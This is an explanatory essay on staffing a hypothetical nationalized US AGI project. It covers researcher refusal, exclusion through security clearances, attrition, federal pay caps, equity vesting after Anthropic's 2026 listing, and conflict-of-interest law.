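# Researcher attrition and refusal in a nationalized AGI project

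## What a government-run AGI project would ask of its researchers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. In the United States, private companies lead the attempt to build it, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies are known as frontier labs because they train the most capable models. Some writers and officials have proposed or predicted a federal takeover of this work. In a nationalized AGI project, a government would own or direct a single effort to build AGI and limit access to people it has vetted.

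As of early December 2026, the United States had no nationalized AGI project, so any estimate of its staffing is an inference from similar cases, such as the Manhattan Project (which built the first atomic bombs), the weapons laboratories that followed, and technology companies whose employees have objected to military work. Staffing matters because the people who know how to train frontier models have private employers and other places to go, and many are not American citizens. If enough of them declined to join, the project might lose some of its lead, meaning how far ahead it is in time of its nearest rival, which most writers take to be China. It might also lose safety capacity, meaning the people, skills and standing it has for finding and fixing dangerous behaviour in its models.

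Planning documents for such a project tend to leave out what it would ask of its researchers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. In one, a "US National Project", the government races to build the technology and control it globally. Barnett and Scher, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, think this project carries a high risk of losing control of the AI, of war and of a bad political order becoming permanent. They also see advantages, since the government could impose safeguards centrally and dangerous models would spread less. Their summary lists seven challenges for the project but not recruitment, although keeping a lead and avoiding misaligned AI both depend on who does the work.

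### Three designs

"Government-run" can mean several quite different employers, and most of what a researcher would have to accept follows from which one it is.

The most literal version is a civil-service agency like NASA or the National Security Agency. Researchers would become federal employees. Congress and the executive branch would set their pay on public scales, which are far below what frontier labs offer. Most federal civil-service posts are open only to American citizens and nationals, with narrow exceptions. Federal conflict-of-interest law also bars employees from working on matters that affect their own investments, so a researcher who arrived with shares in a frontier lab would probably have to sell them or get a waiver. Anyone with access to classified work would need a security clearance, a government finding that a person may receive classified information. They would also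 have to submit later writing on the subject for review before publishing it.

A contractor-run national laboratory loosens some of these constraints. The government owns the site and pays for the work, while a university or company operates it and employs the staff. Los Alamos began this way in 1943, with the University of California as operator, and the Department of Energy runs all but one of its 17 national laboratories on the same model today. Because the staff are not civil servants, the operator can pay them outside the federal scales, within what the department agrees to reimburse. It can also hire foreigners for open research. But the clearance rules for classified work apply whoever the employer is, and an AGI project run for national security would presumably classify most of its core staff's work.

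Under soft nationalization, the government leaves the labs in private hands and controls them through contracts, security rules, equity stakes or vetoes. Researchers keep their employer, salary and shares. They need clearances only for work that the government classifies, and the company can assign uncleared staff to the rest. Export law may still restrict what foreign researchers can work on, since American rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. How much changes for staff depends on how far the government goes. An outside auditor would barely affect researchers' daily work, but an order to move all frontier training into a classified facility would make their conditions similar to those at a national laboratory, though with better pay.

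The same researcher, with the same views, would face different conditions depending on how the government organized the project. A civil-service agency ordinarily could not hire a Canadian citizen who works on model training at a frontier lab and holds a large amount of its stock. A national laboratory could hire her, at a salary between civil-service and frontier-lab pay, but she would have trouble getting access to the project's classified core, where she is most needed. Under soft nationalization she would keep her current job, but some colleagues might no longer be able to talk to her about their work.

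The designs also differ in what happens if a researcher does nothing. A new agency or laboratory has to persuade each person to apply, move and sign. When the government takes control of an existing company, the staff are already there and anyone who objects has to resign. The same doubts could therefore keep a researcher from joining a new project but not be enough to make them leave an existing one. This seems to be a strong reason to expect fewer early losses from soft nationalization, though it is little help in predicting how long people would stay.

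Real projects might mix the designs. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, did much to popularise the idea of a government AGI project. He imagined labs, cloud companies and the state joined in something like a defence contract, with the core researchers moved to a secure site. They would formally still work for companies but live under rules closer to those of a weapons laboratory.

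### Who the staff would be

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each employ thousands of people. A government project would mainly need those who design and carry out large training runs, build the software and clusters for them, or test the finished models and try to make them safe. It would need few of the many employees who sell products, write policy, run offices or maintain services for customers.

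Aschenbrenner put the core research team at a few hundred people. This is one well-placed observer's estimate, and it does not settle who counts as core. An engineer who keeps tens of thousands of chips running through a months-long training job may be as hard to replace as the scientist who planned it. If the core is 300 people, thirty resignations would remove a tenth of it, even though they would barely change the combined headcount of the labs. If most of the thirty came from one team, the project could lose nearly everyone who understood a particular part of the system. Average attrition across a company or the industry may therefore be a poor measure of the damage.

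Employees' views in late 2026 also bear on whether they would join a race to build AGI. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, cites Axios reporter Madison Mills's finding that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. Some want to stop training new ones. A researcher who thinks private competition is reckless might welcome a single project under public control, or might refuse to help a government build something she does not want anyone to build.

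### Five ways of losing people

Refusal is a researcher's choice not to join the project, or to join but decline particular work, for example by working on safety testing but not on weapons. The reasons may be moral, political, financial or family-related. They are hard for outsiders to tell apart because the reason a researcher gives may not be the real one. Someone who doesn't want a pay cut can cite a moral objection instead.

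Exclusion is the loss of a willing researcher who cannot obtain the required access. The government makes this decision, either through its citizenship rules or through a finding about the person's foreign ties, finances or conduct. Raising pay or making a better case for the mission would not bring these researchers back. That would require changing the rules or designing the project so that part of the work stays open.

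A third loss is the time researchers spend waiting for clearance. Someone who is willing to join and will eventually qualify may wait months, and in a field where models improve within months, even a temporary absence is a real loss. Some will take another job while they wait and then decline to join.

Researchers who join may later leave because they tire of the conditions, disagree with a decision, or conclude that the project's purpose has changed. These departures come with less warning than an initial refusal and can do more harm to the project, because others have come to rely on the person's knowledge of the system.

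The last loss is reduced effort by those who stay. Researchers might work fewer hours, keep doubts to themselves, or do only what they are told. Secrecy can have a similar effect on researchers with no grievance, because it keeps them from colleagues who could quickly answer their questions. This is not strictly attrition, which means losing staff, so it does not show up in headcounts.

The five losses compound, and they occur at different times. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project wants a core of 300 researchers. If 10% refuse, 270 remain. If a fifth of those willing to join cannot get access, 216 remain. If half of those are still waiting for clearance after six months, 108 are at work, just over a third of the planned number. After two years, all 216 have been cleared but a tenth have left, so 194 remain. If they work at nine-tenths of their former pace, their output equals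 that of about 175 people at full pace. In this example, waiting for clearance causes the largest loss at six months and none by two years, while exclusion reduces the staff throughout. The order of the steps also matters, because a foreign researcher who would have refused anyway should be counted only under refusal. An estimate that adds the share of foreigners to the share of objectors will count some people twice.

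### How things stood in early December 2026

The best-known official proposal came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended in its annual report that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Commission proposed multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and priority in the supply of what they need. This is much closer to soft nationalization than to the secret government laboratory that the name suggests. Congress has not created the programme.

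A year later President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order and compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, and to use it to train AI models that speed up research in fields such as energy and materials. As a government-run AI effort at contractor-run laboratories, the mission has the right institutional structure for a nationalized AGI project. But its goal is scientific discovery, and the frontier labs take part as partners that keep their own staff and continue to train their own models.

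Public ownership of AI companies was discussed more in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pitched Trump on handing over shares in his company in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. By June 2026, senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government buying shares (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Around the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock. Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned his peers that people who want to nationalize the labs had the momentum.

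In late September, Trump told TIME that he would not nationalize the frontier labs but "might" take stakes in them. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, adds that OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5% stake in July, while Anthropic and the administration denied discussing one. Such stakes are less unusual than they once were. The government had acquired stakes in 41 companies during Trump's second term, according to a Cato Institute count cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and late in the year Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

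Whether this amounts to nationalization depends partly on how the word is defined. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that the process begins with equity, subsidies, procurement, export controls and vetoes, and that by this definition it is already under way. This is a fair description of the direction, but it settles little about staffing. The stakes he recommends would be passive, with voting rights capped or suspended, and a shareholder of that kind has no say in whom a lab hires or what each employee may see.

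So far the government has gone further in pressuring AI companies than in taking ownership of them. In the first half of 2026 the Commerce Department imposed sweeping export controls on Anthropic and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, treatment that Axios (2026) described as typically reserved for foreign adversaries. Relations later improved, and on 29 September Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk in signing a White House accord on AI safety. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These terms concern how a company checks its models and leave hiring and access to the company.

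On 4 October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force, using the term he had just ordered federal agencies to adopt in place of "artificial intelligence". They are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no statutory authority or budget, and its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*. It therefore cannot employ a research team. In September Michael also said that the government should neither nationalize AI companies nor take part-ownership of them, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael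 urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. The Justice Department's own Super Intelligence Task Force, announced in November, coordinates investigations and prosecutions.

None of these is a nationalized AGI project. The Genesis Mission is closest in form, and the accord and the Force are closest in subject, but nobody has combined frontier research into one effort or made government vetting a general condition of doing that research.

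The latest developments point towards supervision of private labs. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block training runs or releases, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become. Three days later, officials met the accord's signatories and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to have an internal monitoring team and an external auditor by 31 December, then minimum internal standards and a first compliance review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027.

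A full project would very probably need money and authority from Congress, where the Democrats won large majorities in the November elections. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, discusses measures he thinks could win support from both parties. These include tighter export controls, protection for whistleblowers at AI companies, and a requirement that labs stop foreign theft of their models before they train more powerful ones. A security rule like the last one could affect staff quite soon, since an obvious way to guard models is to vet the people who can copy them.

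## Three views of whether researchers would come and whether it matters

Writers mostly address whether researchers would join a nationalized AGI project in passing, while arguing about Chinese espionage or the pace of innovation. Some expect enough researchers to take part. Others think the project would lose people it could not replace. A third possible view is that losses would be heavy but would soon matter little, because AI systems are taking over more of the research.

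### Enough would serve

*IV. The Project*, a chapter of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, gives the fullest account of researchers joining. He presents the chapter mainly as a forecast that some form of government project will be under way between late 2026 and 2028, whether or not anyone likes the idea. Fortune (2025) compared his purpose to that of George Kennan's 1946 "Long Telegram", which warned American officials of the Soviet threat. He was trying to rouse governments and investors, and he gives recruitment only a few sentences.

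Aschenbrenner expects attitudes toward AI to change as suddenly as attitudes toward the coronavirus did in early 2020. Most Americans ignored the virus at first, but within weeks the country shut down and Congress spent more than a tenth of GDP. He expects AI models to improve until nobody can dismiss them, and then a frightening demonstration, perhaps a model that helps novices make bioweapons or breaks into critical systems on its own. The discovery of Chinese spies inside the labs might add to the alarm. He points out that physicists also doubted Leo Szilard's early warnings about an atomic bomb until experimental results persuaded them. If he is right, researchers who would turn down the Pentagon today might accept after such events, so what they say now about government work may be a poor guide to what they would do then.

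The leading labs then merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress pays for the chips and power. Allied countries join, with Britain included because of Google DeepMind. The core team moves to its secure site, where Aschenbrenner expects extreme vetting, constant monitoring, work inside a SCIF (a room built for handling classified material) and "reduced freedom to leave". He does not explain how the government would impose that last condition or why researchers would agree to it.

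He thinks they would come mainly out of duty. He writes that those who get the call will owe their service to "the free world" and will look back on it as the most important thing they ever did. They will give up some comforts, but he thinks life at the site won't be so bad, because the same small circle of people will be there, talking about AGI and lab politics as they do in San Francisco. This argument is better than it may look, because researchers care a good deal about whom they work with, and staying behind is a loss if most of the colleagues they respect move. For the same reason, a few prominent refusals could make it easier for others to refuse.

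The scenario in *Situational Awareness* implies another reason to join that Aschenbrenner does not mention. If the labs merge and the government builds a single trillion-dollar cluster of chips, a researcher who wants to train the most capable models will have nowhere else in the United States to do it. Her best alternative might be a university post or a job at a smaller company. This could bring in more people than patriotism does, provided the merger includes every large lab, since anyone who disliked the project could apply to one that stayed independent.

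Aschenbrenner's evidence for all this is thin. He reports that most of his San Francisco friends, once they considered the idea, found it obvious that the government would step in. This is some evidence of what they believed in 2024 about how the government would act, but they could believe it and still have no intention of moving to the desert.

Sam Altman's support for the idea was more guarded. In a question-and-answer session on X around the start of March 2026, he wrote that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", but that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, as Futurism reported. In a longer quotation on SoylentNews, he also stressed a "close partnership" between governments and AI companies. The Defense Department had just threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the president require companies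 to accept government contracts, and Altman sensed the threat of nationalization behind many of the questions. When a developer asked whether OpenAI's contracts would oblige it to give the department access to an AGI, Katherine Mulligan, who ran OpenAI's national security partnerships, said no. The head of one frontier lab therefore has no objection in principle to a government project, but he did not say whether his researchers would follow him into one.

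### The project would lose people it cannot replace

The economist Tyler Cowen argues against nationalization because he doubts governments can organize the work. TBPN Digest's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026) summarises his argument, which appeared in a column for The Free Press on 15 March 2026. Cowen accepts that top-down control produced the atomic bomb, but says private companies built the strongest AI models, even in China, where the state has a far larger role. He adds that top researchers command tens of millions of dollars and that governments have historically failed to scale up advanced software projects. He therefore sees talent and salary as the constraint.

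High pay alone does not show that these people are irreplaceable, since companies can overpay. The kind of knowledge they have is a stronger reason to think so. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, describes how this knowledge is used in daily lab work. An experiment may produce a miraculous result that nobody can explain, or a training run that seemed unremarkable may disappoint, and someone has to find out why. Researchers make these judgments under great time pressure and partly by feel.

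Their decisions also build on one another. jhallard thinks OpenAI's early investment in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, still shows in its maths and science results. A lab must choose between dense models, which use all their parameters on every input, and sparse ones, which use only some. That choice affects its hardware and what its staff become good at, which in turn limit what it can attempt a year later. On this account, a government could own the chips, the code and the finished models and still not know how to make the next model. If most of one team left at once, nobody would remain to teach their replacements.

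Some of the most useful testimony about exclusion comes from people who want a government-backed project to be secure and to succeed. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris 2025), they spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. A senior researcher at a leading lab told them that "well over 50%" of frontier researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high share of lab employees were Chinese nationals. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and it is weak evidence of how many researchers could get a clearance, since some foreign-born researchers have become American citizens.

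The brothers think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs, often by putting pressure on researchers through relatives in China. They conclude that the government faces a direct trade-off between security and "technical bench depth", because some of the most capable researchers may be working under that pressure. Proper vetting would include questions about where relatives live, checks on past travel, continuous monitoring of communications and inspection of personal phones and laptops. They concede that it slows research and frustrates researchers. In their experience, most labs have a deep cultural aversion to anything beyond token security.

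Harris and Harris don't predict that frustrated researchers would resign, or estimate how many willing ones would fail the checks. To reduce the losses, they propose a faster and better-informed process than the ordinary Top Secret clearance, and much wider use of Limited Access Authorization, which helps the national laboratories hire foreign talent. They also propose an executive order letting labs hire and dismiss people based on background checks. The government would still have to decide what to do with researchers who did not pass. Harris and Harris write that it has executive powers and other tools for this, but they redact the details from the public version. Their account gives good reason to expect that some researchers would be excluded, but it is less useful for estimating how many would be lost once the rules had changed.

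A project could also slow down without losing anyone. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson write that merging Western AGI development should speed up the work by pooling chips. But they also write that a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, that fewer projects could mean less innovation, and that China might try to hinder the merged project, for example by blockading Taiwan. They cannot say whether a merger would speed up or slow down development overall. Their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain.

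None of the factors that Hadshar and Davidson name as slowing a project depends on researchers leaving. Their appendix on whether centralization is inevitable covers economies of scale, the chance that one project gains an overwhelming lead, and the government's security interests, but not staff losses. It would therefore be wrong to cite them as predicting an exodus, or to blame attrition for a delay that a fully staffed project would also suffer.

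The government may also not need to take the risk. Armed forces depend on electricity, steel and jet engines, but private firms produce most of these fairly openly, and the state keeps only the last steps secret, such as the plans of a particular bomber. An advanced AI model might likewise be useful to the military only after someone combines it with secret data and specialised tools. If so, the government could guard the data and tools and leave the researchers at their labs. This argument is weaker if a stolen model would give a rival most of the benefit. Companies have built the tools around models quite cheaply, so the model itself may be what needs protecting, along with the people who know how to train it.

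Kalash thinks outright seizure of the labs is unlikely in most democracies. A government that wanted more control might tighten it gradually, first requiring clearances for key staff, then limiting their travel, then barring them from working for foreign rivals. Because researchers would never face a single decision about whether to join, fewer should resign early, but those who felt they had never agreed to the conditions might resent them more.

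### Losses would matter less each year

No one seems to clearly advocate the view that automation will make staff losses less important. It is an inference from predictions made for other purposes. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that a lab chief who wanted to overthrow the government wouldn't need his employees' cooperation, because AI would already have mostly automated their work. Harris and Harris expect AI research to be "mostly or entirely automated" soon, with millions of AI agents doing the work. More recently, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation but were less sure how much it would speed up AI development. In November, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but that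 they also might not.

If these forecasts are roughly right, each departure would remove a smaller share of the project's capacity as AI systems did more of the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the project has 300 researchers and AI systems that do as much work as another 300. If 60 researchers leave, it loses a tenth of its capacity, compared with a fifth if it had no AI systems. Once the AI systems do the work of 2,700 people, it would lose only 2% from the same 60 departures. AI systems also need no salary and cannot resign, and the project would have them from the start if the labs brought their models into the merger.

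The arithmetic assumes that AI systems can do the same work as the people who left, which may be false. If a person has to choose each large experiment and judge whether to trust the result, the number of people who can do this well limits how much the project can do. Losing a fifth of them could cut output by nearly a fifth, however many AI systems are running. The absolute loss would grow over time, because each person would be directing more work.

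How much refusals would hurt also depends on when the project starts. Aschenbrenner wants the government to act a couple of years before AI begins to improve itself very quickly, so that there is time to secure the labs and build a working merged lab. But human researchers would still be doing much of the work in those years, so refusals would hurt more. A government that waited would need fewer researchers but would have less time to replace any it lost.

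Some jobs might become more important as others disappear. *Situational Awareness* describes an imagined crisis at the height of automation, in which the safety measurements are ambiguous, intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the model, and someone must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A project with plenty of automated engineers could still have too few people who can give good advice on that decision. So the inference is more convincing for people who write and run training code than for people who judge whether a model is safe.

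### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts, and pay is the easiest to investigate. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that companies have far more AI talent than governments partly because they pay much higher salaries, and that fixing this would take a long time, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He was discussing how a government could match the companies' technical competence, so his remark bears on a national project only indirectly. The main questions for the project are how large a pay cut researchers would accept and whether it could avoid the cut by employing them through contractors. Researchers' existing wealth makes this harder to predict. Mowshowitz mentioned that Anthropic was due to go public on 19 November 2026, and staff who can sell their shares can afford either to take a government salary or to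 turn one down.

In a small example of restricted access, the government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to the announcement quoted in *Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economics blog Cowen co-writes. The episode shows that officials will exclude lab staff by nationality at short notice. A project that depended on the same people might make exceptions, and much of the difference between Aschenbrenner's picture and the Harrises' worries is over how many.

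Willingness is harder to judge, because recognising the stakes can lead people either to join or to refuse. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He takes the power of AI as seriously as Aschenbrenner does. But PJ Media's *AI Companies and Designers Begging the Government to Force Them to Slow* (2026) reports that he has concluded no company can responsibly build AGI without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. A public project meant to slow down might therefore attract him, while one set up to beat China probably would not. Aschenbrenner's appeal to duty works only on people who think duty requires building AGI quickly.

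The evidence on replaceability is also mixed. Pieter Garicano and Simon Grimm, quoted on Marginal Revolution (2026), observe that Meta has offered salaries of over $100 million and is spending more on chips this year than Germany spends on defence, yet is still failing to catch up. If Meta cannot catch up with that much money, a government that lost its best teams might not manage it either. But Meta's case also suggests that hiring famous individuals is not enough and that a lab's strength may lie in how its people work together, so a merger that kept whole teams intact might survive some prominent departures. Researchers also told Harris and Harris that some insights worth a tenfold gain in training efficiency take only ten minutes to explain to another expert. Such knowledge is easy to steal, but a project also keeps it when one person leaves if colleagues have already learned it, whereas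 the judgement that jhallard describes is much harder to pass on.

The effect of any loss depends on who leaves. Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because he thought it was the more responsible company, then left Anthropic too. If people like him go first, the project loses some of its most safety-minded staff and, in his case, a specialist in training models. Exclusion would remove people because of their citizenship or family ties, regardless of their views on safety. Low pay would tend to drive away people with the best offers elsewhere. Losing a tenth of the staff could therefore leave very different teams, depending on the cause. Forethought warns that a single project would leave fewer independent experts able to expose malpractice. Former researchers could fill part of that gap if secrecy rules let them speak.

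## What the government could pay, and whether it could make people stay

Tyler Cowen's case against nationalization rests partly on pay, and federal salary limits lend it some support. Most professional civil servants are on the General Schedule, the government's standard pay scale. Even with the supplement for expensive cities, their salary cannot exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate scale for senior political appointees. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) lists that level as $197,200 for 2026 in *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*. Some senior scientists can earn up to $228,000, the maximum in OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST*.

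Two special authorities allow somewhat higher pay. Under critical pay, OPM can let an agency offer up to $253,100, a cabinet secretary's official rate, for a post that needs rare expertise. The president can approve a higher salary, but the law allows at most 800 critical-pay posts across the government. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, can hire scientists for fixed terms without the usual civil-service competition. This mainly makes hiring faster, since most of these hires have roughly the same pay ceiling as other senior scientists. For five designated posts, DARPA can pay up to 150% of a cabinet secretary's rate, or about $380,000.

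A contractor-run laboratory could pay more, because the cap limits only what the government reimburses for each person. The cap was $671,000 for 2025, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024). In *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026* (2026), the consultants Shire and Buchanan used the statutory formula to calculate a cap of $695,000 for 2026. The cap covers salary, bonuses and deferred pay, and auditors can reject a smaller sum if they think it unreasonable for the job. Crowell & Moring's *Compensation Caps Rule Finalized* (2016) notes that agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists. A project might therefore be able to exceed the cap without a new law, if several hundred exceptions would still count as narrow.

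### What the labs pay

Frontier labs pay far more than any of these limits, and not only to famous researchers. OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025. Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var* (2026), a Swedish report on accounts the Guardian had covered, puts their average at just under £791,000 in pay and just over £1.5 million in shares. The total is about $3 million, or fifteen times the General Schedule ceiling. The share figure is an accounting cost, and staff could not freely sell the shares. The average also covers everyone in the subsidiary, so it is a poor guide to what a particular researcher earned.

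*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi 2026) reports that competition between the labs in 2025 drove the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. A government might not have to match these. They arose because several rich companies were bidding for the same few people, and merging all the labs would end the bidding.

Most of the money is in equity, meaning shares or options to buy them. Equity usually vests, which means it becomes the employee's property in instalments over several years, and anyone who leaves early loses the unvested part. If the company's value rises in the meantime, a grant that looked like a supplement to salary can end up worth many times the salary.

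This happened at Anthropic, which listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* (2026) puts employees' holdings at about $232 billion at that price, or nearly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 staff. Holdings vary widely, because people who joined early got options when the company was worth far less. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, reports that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would now have about $66 million on average once it vests.

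Nobody outside Anthropic knows exactly how much equity each employee holds. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper* reports an estimate by Hill.com, a marketplace for private-company shares, that about 600 employees each hold more than $100 million. They may not be the researchers a project would most want, since a junior administrator who joined in 2022 may hold more than an eminent scientist who joined this year.

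For recruitment, the important distinction is between vested and unvested equity. Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion on 30 September, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). They could lose the remaining $46 billion or so by leaving, not counting the company's separate share grants. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill.com, told CNN that very few people had left Anthropic and that staff understood what they might give up by going. His firm has an interest in such stories, but the explanation is plausible.

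Vested equity makes it easier to leave, whether for a government job or for none. Anthropic let staff other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and will let them sell another 35% after its next results, so many of them will have a good deal of cash during 2027. OpenAI, by contrast, has put off its listing. Its president, Greg Brockman, thinks it will be ready to list in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). Just before that listing would be about the worst time for a government to ask OpenAI's researchers to move.

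### Shares and the conflict-of-interest law

Section 208 of the federal criminal code, a conflict-of-interest law, could make researchers sell their shares. It applies to any "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect an executive-branch employee's finances (Office of Government Ethics, *5 C.F.R. Part 2640*, 2016). The statute sets no minimum amount, but the Office of Government Ethics has exempted interests it considers too small or remote to matter (Office of Government Ethics, *18 U.S.C. § 208*).

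In most federal jobs, an employee who owns shares in one company can leave decisions about that company to someone else. This would hardly work in an AGI project. Writing training code might not count as a particular matter, but choosing whose model to build on, which cloud company to pay or which private training runs to permit very probably would. A senior researcher who held Anthropic shares and stayed out of all such decisions would be of limited use. She could ask for a waiver, but an official would have to find that her $44 million interest was not substantial enough to affect her integrity, which would be hard to justify.

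The usual solution is to sell the shares, and the tax code makes this easier. Suppose a researcher owns $20 million of shares that cost her $1 million. If she sold them, she would normally owe about $4.5 million in federal tax, or 23.8% of the gain. If the Office of Government Ethics first gives her a certificate of divestiture, she can put the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds within 60 days and defer the tax until she sells those. Henry Paulson used this provision when he sold nearly $500 million of Goldman Sachs stock to become Treasury secretary in 2006.

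A certificate does not compensate her if the price rises after she sells. By early December, Anthropic's shares stood 45% above their listing price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). If she had sold $20 million in shares at the listing price, she would have missed a gain of $9 million, twice the tax she had deferred. The shares had also fallen below the listing price for a time, so a cautious person might welcome the chance to diversify without paying tax at once. A certificate does not cover unvested equity, because she does not own it yet.

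The administration has dealt with part of this problem. In December 2025 it announced the Tech Force, a programme to bring technologists into government for two years, some of them on leave from private companies. Section 209, another criminal statute, bars outside pay for government work, and recruits feared that it would make them give up shares that vested while they were away. Kupor (2026), in *Pounding the Rock at OPM*, called this "an existential challenge", since nearly everyone his office wanted to recruit from industry had such deferred pay.

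In March 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that such shares can generally keep vesting. The office reasoned that the company had awarded them for earlier work, before anyone discussed government service, and that the employee would also get them on any other kind of leave. It was more wary of new, discretionary grants made around the time a company nominates someone. Ethics experts interviewed for Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) were sceptical of the arrangement.

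Even if the opinion is right, it would fit an AGI project poorly. OPM had asked the office to assume that recruits would stay out of anything affecting their home company, and had described them as working on discrete technology projects, not setting policy. The office also assumed that the company was large and that the agency was one of its many customers. It said that a contract making up a large part of the company's revenue could be a problem, and it did not address start-ups. Most of these assumptions would be doubtful for a researcher on leave from a frontier lab if the project were that lab's main customer and regulator.

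Labs could instead pay people for their unvested shares before they join the government. In *Crandon v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court held that Boeing had not broken section 209 by making large payments to executives who were about to take government jobs, because they were not yet federal employees. But a lab has little reason to pay its best people to leave, so the government would probably have to make these payments a condition of a merger.

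How the project is set up matters more here than how generous the law is. Section 208 covers executive-branch employees, so it would not apply to staff at a contractor-run laboratory, although their contracts would have their own conflict rules. Under soft nationalization, employees' shares would keep vesting.

### What it would cost to pay them

If the project employed 500 researchers and paid each of them $5 million a year, it would spend $2.5 billion a year on their pay. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times count made after their first-quarter results. The researchers' pay would be about 0.3% of that, so a government with enough money for the chips could afford it.

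The government might also have to compensate the researchers for the shares they gave up. If each left behind $40 million of unvested equity, compensating all 500 would cost $20 billion. The government would pay this only once, and it is less than 3% of what the four companies planned to invest in a year.

*Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that keeping hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be "prohibitively expensive for federal budgets". The report is about AI security experts whom agencies might need in an emergency, and its claim is probably right for an ordinary agency's budget. Cost would be much less of an obstacle for a project already buying chips on the scale of the largest technology companies. The institute's other objection, that existing pay ceilings would probably make such salaries impossible, applies to any agency,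 whatever its budget.

Moving the project to a national laboratory would not solve the pay problem by itself. With reimbursement capped at $695,000, the operator would have to cover the other $4.3 million for each researcher, or about $2.15 billion a year for all 500. No university could do that for long. The project would need exceptions to the cap for nearly its whole core staff, or an act of Congress.

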